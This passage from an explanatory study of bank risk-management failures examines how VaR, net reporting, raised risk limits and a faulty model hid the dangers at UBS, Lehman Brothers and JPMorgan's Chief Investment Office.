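UBS made the problem worse by basing its hedges on past price movements, which the VaR figure also depended on. If the largest fall in the data had been 2%, for example, a hedge against the first 4% of losses would have covered every loss that a historical simulation could produce. The calculated VaR would then have been zero, however large the position.

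Senior managers also received the figures as net exposure, which is what remains of a position in a report after hedges have been subtracted. Positions that UBS considered hedged did not appear in the totals at all, even when the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. With $10 billion of securities and first-loss protection of 4%, the results would be:

| Fall in value | Loss on the securities | Paid by the hedge | Loss to the bank |
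|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0 |
| 4% | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $0 |
| 10% | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 30% | $3.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.6 billion |

The net report would have shown a manager no exposure in any of these cases, because UBS counted a partial hedge as a complete one. Subtracting $0.4 billion of protection from $10 billion of securities would have shown $9.6 billion at risk.

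Net reporting explains only part of the omission, because UBS had not yet directly hedged some of its super senior tranches. It overlooked those positions solely because they were rated AAA.

### The size of the losses

UBS wrote down its super senior tranches by about $21.7 billion, or 43% of their $50 billion face value, compared with the 30% fall in the example. Its total write-downs from the crisis reached about $42.8 billion by August 2008. The Commission attributed the other $21.1 billion to DRCM and to trades in AAA-rated securities by the unit that managed the bank's cash.

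In August 2007 UBS had 173.8 billion Swiss francs of "long" exposure to the American mortgage market, which would lose money if prices fell, and 66.1 billion francs of "short" exposure, which would gain. Even if every short position had been a perfect hedge, 107.7 billion francs would have remained unhedged. A single bank-wide total, gross or net, would have been alarming if it counted partial hedges correctly.

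Many hedges were far from perfect. Fortune reported that one desk that traded home equity loans had hedged subprime securities with positions in investment-grade ones. The subprime securities lost value much faster than the hedges gained it.

By the end of 2009 UBS had written down more than 50 billion francs, the largest amount of any European bank. In October 2008 the Swiss government agreed to put in 6 billion francs of capital, and a fund set up by the Swiss National Bank later took over $39.6 billion of securities.

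### What executives and directors saw before August 2007

Managers in the investment bank knew the mortgage positions of their individual units, but according to UBS, nobody assessed the combined credit risk across the bank, and units assessed the risk of the same positions differently. Senior management had no concise overview of the total. The internal reports it received were optimistic until mid-2007, and cited the hedges, the AAA ratings and how easily UBS could supposedly sell the securities. The CDO desk was convinced that it could sell or hedge all $50 billion at short notice.

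When the Commission, which supervised UBS, asked about subprime risks in early March 2007, the bank replied that its investment bank had fully hedged them and was even "overhedged", so that it would gain from a fall. Zuberbühler admitted that his staff should have asked for a breakdown of the individual positions. He added that supervisors depend on a bank's own data, and so look at the same "radar screens" as its managers.

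The board and the executives were conservative about the risks they could see, and UBS repeatedly rejected requests for higher risk limits and for particular takeover loans. After heavy losses on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, UBS preferred securities that it could trade easily to loans that it could not. AAA-rated mortgage securities appeared to fit that policy.

Managers in the investment bank understood the danger only in late July 2007, while preparing the second-quarter accounts. On 6 August they told the group's executives and the Chairman's Office, made up of the chairman and two full-time vice-chairmen. On 14 August UBS announced a quarterly profit of 5.6 billion Swiss francs and warned about the months ahead. It announced write-downs of about 4 billion francs on 1 October and a further $10 billion in December.

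### Warnings from other sources

UBS also ran stress tests, which were its executives' main tool for managing risk, but staff had based the scenarios on historical statistics and rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The Commission criticised the bank's governing bodies for not challenging the scenarios enough. The tests also used the same optimistic assumptions about AAA-rated securities as VaR, so they gave executives little independent information.

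The size of the balance sheet was a cruder measure, but it did not depend on a rating or a price history. Its rapid growth had worried senior managers since 2005. A group risk committee nevertheless rejected a request for hard limits in March 2007, and UBS did not introduce them until the middle of the year. Under a balance-sheet limit, $10 billion of super senior securities would have counted as $10 billion, however they were hedged. Such a limit would also have treated safe and dangerous assets alike, so UBS and many other large banks considered balance-sheet limits unsuitable for controlling risk.

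UBS got a more specific warning from the losses at DRCM. It wrote down the fund's holdings by 150 million francs in the first quarter of 2007, after hedges had offset only part of the losses, and announced on 3 May that it would close the fund. In an analysis of the losses, internal auditors told the group risk committee that the tranches protecting a super senior holder can erode suddenly in a falling market. The Commission found no evidence that anyone pursued the point. The committee requested a "Deep Dive" into whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

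The internal auditors audited the investment bank many times but never warned about subprime securities, though they repeatedly criticised its computer systems and its procedures for approving new products.

The bank's analysts published pessimistic research on American mortgages, including an investor presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" They also questioned whether models could value subprime securities properly. But they did not expect AAA-rated securities to lose value. An executive who read all their work would have had good reason to stop buying subprime mortgages, but less reason to worry about the $50 billion.

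The business managers reached the opposite conclusion to the analysts. In a paper from late May 2007, the fixed-income division forecast considerable growth in securitisation and noted that this would require much higher VaR limits. So the limits still constrained the business to some extent, even though super senior tranches barely counted towards them. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press summary of the shareholder report, said that the mortgage desks asked for higher limits that year. The Commission wrote only that managers "had considered requesting" an increase to hold more super senior tranches.

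### UBS removes the mortgages from VaR

Backtesting could not have given an early warning about these positions. They caused no exceptions while their recorded prices stayed steady, and by the time prices collapsed, the bank could no longer sell them without heavy losses.

In the first quarter of 2008 UBS stopped including its American mortgage exposures in its daily VaR. According to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, the bank said VaR was "neither an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions" nor a suitable tool for controlling them. This is reasonable, since a ten-day VaR means little for securities that nobody will buy. But the VaR figure no longer covered the bank's most damaging positions, so comparing exceptions in 2007 with those in 2008 would be misleading.

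### How far VaR was to blame

In its 2010 report, UBS listed excessive trust in statistical models, including VaR and stress tests, as one of nine causes of the losses. The others included a poorly planned growth strategy, cheap internal funding, the absence of balance-sheet limits, and a pay system that rewarded revenue without enough regard for risk. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission agreed with the bank's analysis and concluded that a combination of weaknesses, rather than any single factor, explained the write-downs.

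This conclusion is convincing but limited. Credit Suisse also used VaR and had the same supervisor, yet its exposure was substantially different, so using VaR was not enough to produce losses on this scale. But UBS listed nine causes without estimating how much each contributed, so VaR may have done a great deal of harm or very little.

The causes were also connected, because confidence in the risk figures made several other safeguards seem unnecessary. UBS charged its businesses the same rate for funding partly because its leaders believed that risk controls would catch any excess. They set no hard limits on the balance sheet because they expected to manage risk by other means. A low VaR also reduced the capital needed for super senior tranches and kept the positions out of important reports.

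The original mistake was the belief that an AAA rating meant the same thing for a super senior tranche as for a government bond. A better VaR model would have needed different assumptions about those tranches, but the people who built the model shared that belief. Reporting the gross amount would have been much easier because it required no forecast. The report needed only one line showing $50 billion of super senior tranches and another showing how much of the loss the hedges would cover. Executives who trusted the rating might still have accepted the position, but they would have had a chance to ask why the bank held so much of one kind of asset.

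The Commission found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bonuses, or that risk staff had seen the danger and ignored it. It did find that UBS had broken the legal requirement of proper business conduct by failing to assess and limit the risks of its super senior tranches and other mortgage-related securities. It also maintained that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold, which excused the supervisors as well as the bank. That judgement is hard to apply to the whole episode, because some competitors had begun reducing their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006.

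In July 2008 UBS replaced the Chairman's Office with board committees, including a risk committee made up entirely of independent directors. It later set limits on balance-sheet growth, adopted common rules for recording and valuing positions, and began sending every director and group executive a monthly report on the bank's performance and risks.

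## Lehman Brothers in 2006–2008: a risk limit that was raised when it was reached

Executives at UBS overlooked $50 billion of mortgage securities partly because the bank's risk figures barely reflected them. At Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, the firm-wide risk figure did rise as the danger grew, but management raised the limit on it three times, from $2.3 billion in late 2006 to $4.0 billion about a year later. On 15 September 2008 Lehman filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy ever.

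*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) gives the fullest account of what Lehman's directors knew. The bankruptcy court had appointed Valukas, a lawyer, to find out why Lehman failed and whether the bankrupt firm had grounds to sue anyone. The report is 2,209 pages long, as he told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010).

### How the risk appetite figure worked

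Lehman called its figure "risk appetite". *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005), the firm's presentation to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), defined it as the revenue Lehman was "prepared to lose" in a year, at 95% confidence. The figure combined market risk, credit risk (borrowers or trading partners failing to pay) and event risk (a sudden loss from a single event).

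Risk appetite therefore covered more kinds of risk and a much longer period than VaR, which Lehman also calculated. Jeffrey Goodman, a senior risk manager, told the SEC in July 2007 that Lehman treated VaR as a "speed bump" and risk appetite as the hard limit. The longer period made risk appetite harder to check, because a year's losses should exceed the figure only about once in twenty years, which is too rare for backtesting.

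The limit depended on how much Lehman could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. As a simplified example, suppose a firm expects revenue of $20 billion, has costs of $14 billion and wants a profit of at least $4 billion. It can afford to lose $2 billion. If it raises its revenue forecast to $21 billion, it can afford to lose $3 billion, so a 5% increase in the forecast raises the limit by 50%. Such a limit rises in good years, when a firm is already inclined to expand.

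Staff calculated each day how much of its risk limit each business, each division and the whole firm had used. Management set the limits at the start of each year and presented the firm-wide one to the board, though Valukas could not tell whether directors were meant to approve it or only note it. If the firm exceeded that limit, a committee of Lehman's top executives, its chief risk officer and its chief financial officer had to decide what to do. One executive said the firm had to cut risk immediately. Most others said senior management could instead grant a temporary reprieve or raise the limit, as JPMorgan's managers did in 2012. The executives pushing for growth could also relax the main constraint on it.

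### From $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion

Lehman had mostly bought mortgages and loans to repackage and sell them. In 2006 it decided to buy and hold more investments with its own money, mainly commercial property, private equity stakes and leveraged loans (loans to heavily indebted companies, often to pay for takeovers). Management planned to increase the balance sheet, capital and risk appetite by 15% a year, but the first increase in the risk limit was 43%.

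| Date | Firm-wide limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2006 | $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion | Management raises the limit for the 2007 financial year and tells the board in January |
| Late May 2007 | $3.3 billion | Lehman commits to buying the property company Archstone but leaves it out of the figure |
| 19 June 2007 | $3.3 billion | Directors hear that the figure averaged $2.6 billion in the previous quarter |
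| August 2007 | $3.3 billion | Risk staff add Archstone, and the figure is clearly over the limit |
| 7 September 2007 | $3.3 billion to $3.5 billion | Management raises the limit, but the figure stays above it |
| 15 October 2007 | $3.5 billion | Management tells the board that Lehman has exceeded its limit |
| By December 2007 | $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion | Management raises the limit again |

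Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for a limit of $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion for 2007. The $3.3 billion limit was apparently a compromise with other senior managers. To justify it, Lehman changed how it calculated the limit. The previous year's method would have produced a limit several hundred million dollars lower.

At the June board meeting, Christopher O'Meara, the chief financial officer, reported that average use from March to May was $2.6 billion, or 79% of the limit. By the day of the meeting, daily use was almost $3.3 billion. Directors might also have reacted differently if O'Meara had pointed out that the average was 13% above the previous year's limit of $2.3 billion.

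Even the daily figure left out Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 apartments. Lehman and a partner had agreed to buy it for about $22 billion. Lehman committed $250 million of long-term equity, $8.5 billion of debt and about $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", a stake it planned to resell to other investors within months. The board did not consider the deal in advance, although management discussed it with directors in June.

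Lehman normally counted a deal toward its risk limit as soon as it committed to the deal. It left Archstone out for almost three months because risk staff kept getting different results that they considered unreasonable, so an exposure they could not yet measure counted as zero. Antoncic told Valukas that she had not known about the omission and "hit the roof" when she found out. If staff had included Archstone and a smaller property deal from the start, Lehman would have been over its limit for much of the summer.

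The September increase came after Antoncic had warned on 28 August that revenue might slow, which under Lehman's own method was a reason to lower the limit. In an e-mail exchange of 10 September, Ballentine agreed to a request to allocate the fixed income division's higher limit, including a share for real estate (Ballentine, 2007, *Daily Risk Appetite and VaR Report*). Goodman admitted to the SEC in October that Lehman probably should not have raised the limit when it did.

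The increases did not end the breach. Valukas gives an average excess of $41 million in July 2007, $608 million in September and $708 million in January 2008. The table he cites is titled "High Yield Total", so these amounts may cover only the high-yield loan business.

Part of the increase in risk appetite came from more volatile markets, and Lehman made few large new commitments after the summer. Selling had also become difficult because the market for large commercial property deals was "virtually closed" by late July. Raising the limit the first time probably did the most harm, because at the end of 2006 Lehman could still have declined the deals that later filled it.

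The SEC, which supervised Lehman, knew of the breaches and did not object as long as staff reported them to senior management. The Office of Thrift Supervision, another of Lehman's federal supervisors, concluded in 2008 that the breaches had contributed to "major failings in the risk management process".

### Single large deals

The firm-wide figure could not show whether Lehman's risk came from many deals or a few, so the firm had a separate limit on single leveraged loans. This limit capped the amount Lehman expected to lend at $3.6 billion and the estimated loss at $250 million. In its standard presentation on risk management, Lehman listed single-transaction limits alongside risk appetite. It told outsiders it would waive these limits only in "rare circumstances".

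Executives stopped enforcing the limit in late 2006. The ceilings had kept Lehman out of some large takeovers, partly because they depended in part on its equity, which was smaller than its competitors'. Antoncic and Alex Kirk, who ran the credit business, wanted to keep the limit, but chief executive Richard Fuld and two other senior executives overruled them. By July 2007 about 30 deals exceeded the $250 million ceiling, some of them sixfold, and five exceeded the $3.6 billion ceiling. On 24 of its largest loans, Lehman committed about $10 billion more than the limit would have allowed.

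Lehman did not apply the limit to commercial property, although some risk managers wanted it to. An 11% fall in the value of the Archstone bridge equity would have cost Lehman more than the $250 million it was supposed to risk on a leveraged loan. The property group also had its own risk appetite limit, but management eventually decided not to enforce it.

In July 2007, when Lehman was struggling to fund its commitments, senior executive Ian Lowitt wrote to O'Meara, "This is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits."

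Management did not tell the board that it had stopped enforcing the single-transaction limit. Valukas found no evidence that directors had heard of the limit before 2008. In April 2008, a presentation to the board described single-transaction limits as a supplement to the overall risk appetite limit.

### Holdings left out of the stress tests

Every month Lehman estimated its losses in 13 or 14 scenarios, such as the 1987 stock market crash or the Russian financial crisis of 1998. When it began these stress tests in about 2005, it included only freely traded holdings, such as shares and bonds. Leaving out commercial property and private equity made little difference while those investments were small, but Lehman still excluded them as they grew, although a draft internal audit in February 2007 recommended addressing illiquid and concentrated positions. Until late 2007 the tests also left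 out, apparently by mistake, leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet paid out.

In 2008 risk staff ran experimental tests that included the missing property and private equity holdings:

| Test | Loss on holdings already covered | Loss on holdings previously left out | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.0 billion | $7.4 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Second | $2.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $13.4 billion |

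Including the missing holdings made the estimated loss about five times larger, which was more than half of Lehman's capital of roughly $25 billion. By then Lehman had owned these holdings for a long time, and senior management never saw the results.

An earlier stress test suggests that they might have paid attention. In May 2007 Roger Nagioff, the new head of fixed income, showed Fuld a specially prepared test in which Lehman lost $3.2 billion on leveraged loans. Fuld was surprised and concerned, and within a month he and his colleagues authorised a plan to cut loan commitments from about $36 billion to $20 billion. Lehman still made another $25.4 billion of commitments before it largely stopped in August.

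The board's Finance and Risk Committee usually met twice a year. Its September 2007 papers described stress tests of the "trading portfolio" but did not mention the holdings that the tests left out. Its papers for 29 January 2008 said that the tests excluded "real estate owned and private equity", but none of the directors whom Valukas asked remembered noticing this. Henry Kaufman, who chaired the committee, said that the exclusion had not worried him. Another director, John Macomber, would have wanted to know about it if it was material.

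### The examiner's findings

Valukas concluded that the directors had not breached their duty to monitor Lehman's risks. He looked for enough credible evidence to support a court finding against them, and gave several reasons why it was lacking:

- Lehman's charter and the law of Delaware protected directors from personal liability for business decisions. They could be liable only if they had failed to monitor the firm so badly that it amounted to disloyalty or bad faith.
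- Courts usually consider such claims when directors have overlooked illegal conduct. Lehman's risk limits were internal rules, and exceeding them was not against the law.
- Directors received reports on the firm's risks at every meeting. Those reports contained no "red flags" that obliged them to ask more, and the law allowed them to rely on what management told them.

He also found no case against the executives over their risk management, because it was not reckless or irrational. They had not told the board how large the breaches were or how long they lasted, or that they had decided to exceed other limits. But they had told directors more than once that Lehman was deliberately taking more risk.

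These are conclusions about legal liability, and the standard was very favourable to the directors. The lack of red flags is weak evidence that the board was well informed, because management chose what went into the reports.

Valukas did find grounds to sue Fuld, three former chief financial officers and the auditor Ernst & Young over a different summary figure, net leverage, which is a ratio of assets to capital. Lehman had used a device called Repo 105 to move about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet temporarily at the end of a quarter. This reduced the net leverage it reported for the second quarter of 2008 from 13.9 to 12.1. Management had not told the board about the device.

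### Was the board misled?

There is good evidence that the figures misled directors. In June 2007 directors heard an average well below the current level, and even the current level left out Lehman's largest new risk. The stress tests omitted the investments at the centre of the growth strategy. Management also simplified what it told the board. Before a presentation on subprime mortgages in March 2007, an executive wrote that the board was "not sophisticated around subprime market" and that Lehman's president didn't want too much detail. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, the risk manager Vincent DiMassimo told O'Meara that the risk appetite measures had not given clear enough warnings.

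Directors also received misleading information about Lehman's cash reserves. *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity*, a trade-press article, reported that the firm counted billions of dollars of assets as available after pledging them as collateral. Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert quoted in the article, still thought the board should share the blame.

The opposing view is that directors knew what they were accepting. *Lehman's collapse was all its own fault*, a Los Angeles Times column from March 2010, argued that Lehman's officers and directors saw the danger and chose not to avoid it. All the directors told Valukas they had agreed with the growth strategy. They had known about the $1 billion increase in the limit since January 2007. Directors generally said they would have liked to hear more about significant and lasting breaches, but would not necessarily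 have acted on the information. These statements are fairly convincing, because directors who feared a lawsuit had more reason to say that management had deceived them.

The directors probably did choose to take more risk, but without a reliable idea of how much. The balance sheet showed the risk more plainly, as it had at UBS. Net assets grew by 48% between late 2006 and early 2008, and holdings that were hard to sell doubled to about $175 billion.

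Earlier notice of the breach would have given the board a chance to question the Archstone purchase. In July 2007 a Citigroup analyst suggested that the buyers might do better to pay a $1.5 billion fee and abandon the deal. Lehman never seriously considered doing so. It completed the purchase on 5 October, ten days before management told the board that the firm was over its limit.

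## JPMorgan in 2012: a new model halves the reported risk

When Lehman exceeded its risk limit, management raised the limit. JPMorgan Chase did the same in January 2012, but only until it could replace the model that produced the risk figure. The new model cut the reported VaR of the bank's Chief Investment Office from $132 million to $66 million. The office was back under its limit without having reduced its positions, and it went on to lose at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. Newspapers called one of its traders, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale" because his positions were large enough to move the market.

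The most detailed account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which contains a report by staff of both parties, a hearing record and many of the bank's internal e-mails. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, a management task force and a committee of directors released separate reports on their internal investigations in January 2013. The directors agreed with the substance of the task force's findings, but the bank added that regulators might view the facts differently.

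### The office and its credit derivatives

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out, mostly in high-quality bonds. From 2006 it also traded credit derivatives, which its London staff held in the Synthetic Credit Portfolio. Executives described the portfolio as protection against a credit crisis, but the bank's internal auditors called the trading "proprietary position strategies", meaning bets with the bank's own money.

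In a simple credit derivative, the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller compensates the buyer if a particular company defaults. Many of the office's contracts covered an index, which is a standard list of companies. These contracts can make or lose money even if no company defaults. If the market premium for new protection rises, protection bought earlier at a lower premium becomes more valuable. On $10 billion of protection with five years left, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the annual premium gains the buyer roughly $50 million and costs the seller the same amount.

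The portfolio's net notional, the face amount left after subtracting offsetting contracts, grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion on 30 March 2012. Notional amounts are a poor guide to risk, but they give some idea of how hard it would be to close the positions.

In April 2012, staff compared the office's largest positions with the volume of trading in the market. They found that its net position in one index of American companies, $82.2 billion, equalled about 10 to 15 days of all trading in that index. Closing the position while making up no more than a fifth of each day's trading would have taken 50 to 75 trading days. A one-day VaR doesn't reflect how long a position takes to close, and other traders who knew about this one could have moved prices against the bank long before it finished.

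### The order to reduce capital

In late 2011, senior management told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of a bank's assets and trading positions, each weighted by its estimated risk. Regulators require banks to hold capital equal to a percentage of this total. At the basic international minimum of 8%, cutting risk-weighted assets by $13 billion frees about $1 billion of capital.

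The most direct way to make the cut was to close positions, but the traders estimated that closing about a third of the portfolio would cost roughly $500 million. They could also add offsetting positions or change the models that calculated the total. In a December 2011 e-mail, the office planned a reduction of $13 billion, of which $7 billion would come from model changes that left the bank's positions as they were.

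The choice of model could change the result a lot. In January 2012, the office calculated that the portfolio had $20.9 billion of risk-weighted assets. The bank's Quantitative Research group had put the average for December at $40.3 billion. The dates differ, so the comparison is not exact, but at a capital ratio of 8% the gap is about $1.6 billion of capital.

The office also began to add offsetting positions. It kept much of the protection it had bought, and it sold protection on other indices, expecting gains on one side to cover losses on the other. This avoided the immediate cost of closing old positions, but it made the portfolio larger and relied on the two sides moving together. If the bank gains $80 million on one side of such a trade and loses $100 million on the other, its net loss is $20 million. If the gain is only $20 million, the same positions produce a net loss of $80 million.

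Some of the traders were uneasy. One wrote in a January e-mail that the only option was to stop and "let the book simply die", because attempts to control losses were making the portfolio bigger. In another e-mail that month, the writer called the notional amounts "scary". Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, later told the Senate Banking Committee that the strategy had made the portfolio larger and its risks more complex, and that a portfolio meant to protect the bank had created new dangers.

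### The January breaches

The office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had a limit of $125 million. Both limits applied to one-day VaR at 95% confidence, a figure JPMorgan also published in its quarterly reports. From 16 January 2012, the office exceeded its own limit and caused the bank to exceed its limit too.

Staff traced the increase to the credit portfolio. Since the end of December, the office had been adding positions in an index of riskier American companies to "balance the book". The increase under the old model therefore reflected the new trading strategy. The model could have exaggerated the strategy's effect, but the breach was a reason to examine the trades as well as the model.

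According to a March 2012 presentation on market risk limits, JPMorgan's policy required a business over its limit to start reducing its exposure immediately, unless everyone who had set or accepted the limit gave a one-off approval. Dimon approved a temporary 12% increase in the bank-wide limit, to $140 million.

By then the office already expected a new model to solve the problem. An e-mail on 9 January about the bank's VaR gave a figure of around $70 million under "Pat's model", named after the mathematician who had built it, and the sender hoped the model would be approved soon. In another e-mail that month, an employee advised colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", the staff who checked models.

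In a third e-mail, the writer put the office's reported VaR for 26 January at more than $115 million and estimated that the new method would bring it closer to $76 million. The writer expected final approval on Monday, 30 January, with the new method applying to the figures for Friday the 27th, and added that "limit issues should therefore cease". The new model took effect for 27 January, and reported VaR fell by more than the writer had estimated.

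| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Office's VaR limit | $95 million |
| Bank-wide VaR limit | $125 million |
| Temporary bank-wide limit | $140 million |
| Office's VaR under the old model | $132 million |
| Office's VaR under the new model | $66 million |

Under the old model, the office's VaR alone exceeded the normal limit for the entire bank, but under the new model it was 69% of the office's own limit.

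### Weaknesses in the approval

JPMorgan had a procedure for model review, in which a bank's independent staff check a risk model before it may be used. The reviewers were under pressure to finish quickly, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that they approved the model after a hurried review. The mathematician who developed the model reported to the trading side of the office, whose managers wanted a lower figure. That arrangement doesn't prove anyone distorted the model, but it made an independent check more important.

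The model had also undergone little backtesting. If daily results follow a normal distribution and a model's 95% VaR is half the correct size, losses will exceed it on about 20.5% of days instead of 5%. Over 250 trading days, the bank should expect about 51 exceptions instead of 12 or 13, so a full year of data would almost certainly expose the fault. Over only 20 days, it should expect four exceptions instead of one, and there is about a 19% chance of seeing two or fewer, which a reviewer could easily attribute to luck.

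The calculation ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets. Staff had to copy and paste figures between them by hand, as the bank's task force acknowledged in a passage that the New Statesman (2013) reproduced from the writer James Kwak. A wrong column or an old set of prices can go unnoticed, particularly if the result looks plausible. Approving a formula on paper also does not ensure that staff will apply it correctly every evening.

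JPMorgan kept the office's VaR limit at $95 million, despite a proposal to reduce it to $70 million to match the new model. Because the new model gave half the old figure, a VaR of $95 million under it corresponded to about $190 million under the old one. This effectively doubled the risk the office could take without anyone having to ask for a higher limit.

The bank's own explanation makes this omission hard to defend. If the old model had overstated risk, the $95 million limit set under that model was too high for the new one and needed to be recalculated.

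### The formula error

After the losses, JPMorgan's Model Review Group found several errors in the spreadsheets. The best known was in the calculation of daily changes in certain rates. The modeller had intended to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided it by their sum.

Suppose a rate moves from 2.0% to 2.2%. The change is 0.2 percentage points, the average of the two rates is 2.1% and their sum is 4.2%:

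| Method | Calculation | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.2 ÷ 2.1 | 9.5% |
| In the spreadsheet | 0.2 ÷ 4.2 | 4.8% |

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halves every calculated change. If a position loses $10 million for each 1% relative rise in the rate, the correct calculation gives a loss of about $95 million on that day, and the faulty one gives about $48 million. If the error affects every day and every rate, the estimated volatility also falls by half, and so does VaR for positions whose value moves in proportion to those rates.

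The task force said the formula error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR, but it could not tell by how much, partly because the mistake might not have affected every instrument. The error may therefore not explain the whole drop from $132 million to $66 million.

That uncertainty matters a great deal in a portfolio of offsetting positions. Suppose that on a bad day the bank should lose $100 million on one set of contracts and gain $80 million on another:

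| Where the error occurs | First set | Second set | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −$100 million | +$80 million | −$20 million |
| Both sets | −$50 million | +$40 million | −$10 million |
| First set only | −$50 million | +$80 million | +$30 million |
| Second set only | −$100 million | +$40 million | −$60 million |

An error that halves price movements can therefore halve the estimated loss, triple it or turn it into a gain. Without a full recalculation, nobody can say how much of the January drop came from the formula error and how much from the change of method.

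### The portfolio after the change

The office's VaR was now comfortably below its limit, and the portfolio continued to grow. Its net notional tripled between the end of December and the end of March, but the new model hardly reacted:

| Date | VaR, old model | VaR, new model | Old figure divided by new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million | 2.0 |
| 6 April 2012 | $192 million | $68 million | 2.8 |

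Between these dates VaR rose by 45% under the old model and by 3% under the new one. If the formula error had halved all price movements equally, the old model's figure would have stayed at about twice the new one's. By April, either the error was affecting some positions more than others or the two models differed in other important ways.

On 6 April the old model's figure was about twice the office's limit, while the new model's was $27 million below it. If the limit had been cut to $70 million, the office would not have breached it on either date in the table, but it would have had only $2 million to spare in April, which might have restrained further trading. A lower limit could not have fully made up for a model whose figure barely changed with the new positions.

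Four days later, on 10 April, the portfolio's reported loss was about $395 million, almost six times the new VaR and about twice the old one. The loss suggests that the old model did not grossly overstate this portfolio's risk. It is not a fair test of either model, though, because the traders had been valuing positions too favourably and some of the loss probably belonged to earlier days.

JPMorgan went back to the old model in May 2012. In early 2013 it adopted at least its fourth formula for the portfolio since January 2012, according to a news report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. The bank said the latest change matched the calculation to the one it used for similar products and had an insignificant effect on average VaR in the affected businesses. Even so, anyone comparing the portfolio's VaR over those 15 months would have needed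 to know which model produced each figure.

### Why JPMorgan changed the model

The bank told Senate investigators that it replaced the old model because it thought the model overstated the risk, and because the new Basel 2.5 capital rules required a change anyway. Those rules introduced the charge for stressed VaR.

The first reason has some merit. In its e-mails, the office called the new method "full revaluation", which normally means repricing every position under each scenario instead of relying on its sensitivities. This is usually better for tranches, which the portfolio also contained, because their value doesn't move in proportion to losses on the underlying debt, as with the tranches at UBS. A bank could reasonably want a model that handled such positions properly, and a better model can give a lower figure.

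A year of backtesting could have settled whether the old model was too conservative. If the correct exception rate is 5%, the probability of a year without exceptions is about three in a million, so a long run without them would have been strong evidence for the bank's view. But the test would have needed accurate daily results, because some exceptions disappear when traders understate their losses, and even a bad model then looks cautious.

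The capital rules are a weaker explanation. They gave JPMorgan good reason to develop new models early, but they did not require it to approve this one during a breach. American regulators did not put Basel 2.5 into effect until January 2013, so the bank had time for a longer test.

The Subcommittee saw the change as an attempt to lower the office's risk figures and capital requirement, and the e-mails support this view. Before the VaR breaches began, the office already planned to get most of its reduction in risk-weighted assets from models. In January, its staff looked forward to the new model ending their limit problems. In March, when the bank was still disputing how much capital the portfolio needed, one employee wrote that the office would be unable to defend its positions if it had to reduce them, and added, "We need to win on the methodology".

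Both explanations can be partly true. The mathematician may have believed the model was an improvement, while managers valued it mainly because it gave a lower number. The e-mails are better evidence of what the managers wanted than of whether they knew the model was faulty. Nothing in them suggests that anyone inserted the formula error on purpose. Still, people are less likely to look for mistakes in a result they hoped for, and a model that had doubled the office's VaR would surely have been checked more closely.

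### What the change concealed

Press accounts often confused the risk with the losses, as in GlobalCapital's headline *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. A bank calculates what a portfolio has already lost by comparing the current value of its positions with their earlier value, without using VaR. If the office had priced its contracts accurately, the daily accounts would have shown the full loss even if its VaR had been zero.

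The faulty model understated the risk and ended a breach that would otherwise have continued, while the traders' mispricing concealed losses. The two problems came from different calculations, so correcting only the VaR model would have shown executives a large and growing risk in February and March but left the reported losses too small. Correcting only the prices would have revealed the losses while VaR still appeared low.

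The two failures could reinforce each other, though. An executive who saw a modest loss and a modest VaR had two apparently separate reasons for confidence. If either figure had been high, someone might have checked how the other was calculated.

The news report that Better Markets reproduced went further than the GlobalCapital headline, describing the loss as "fueled by" the new formula. This is plausible but hard to prove. Under the old model, the office would have been far over its limit in late January and early April. It would have had to reduce its positions or get executives to approve a series of exceptions. They had just approved one, and Lehman's executives had shown in 2007 that a bank can keep making exceptions for a long time. The portfolio also had $51 billion of net notional before the model changed, so some losses were likely in any case. The new model removed an obstacle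 to the portfolio's later growth, but no one can say how much of the $6.2 billion loss it accounts for.

### Model-risk rules in 2012 and in 2026

JPMorgan approved this model less than a year after American regulators issued their main guidance on risk models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it jointly on 4 April 2011. It covered "model risk", the danger of loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused.

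Under the guidance, banks were supposed to have models validated by people who had not developed them, would not use them and had no stake in whether the models passed. These validators were supposed to examine the model's theory, check that it worked as designed, and compare its results with actual outcomes, for example by backtesting. The guidance also warned that user-built spreadsheets were particularly prone to error.

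JPMorgan partly met this standard because it had a separate group to review models. But the group approved a model that had little backtesting and relied on a manual process, at a time when the office needed a lower figure. Requiring independent review is of limited use if the reviewers cannot delay a model until they finish testing it.

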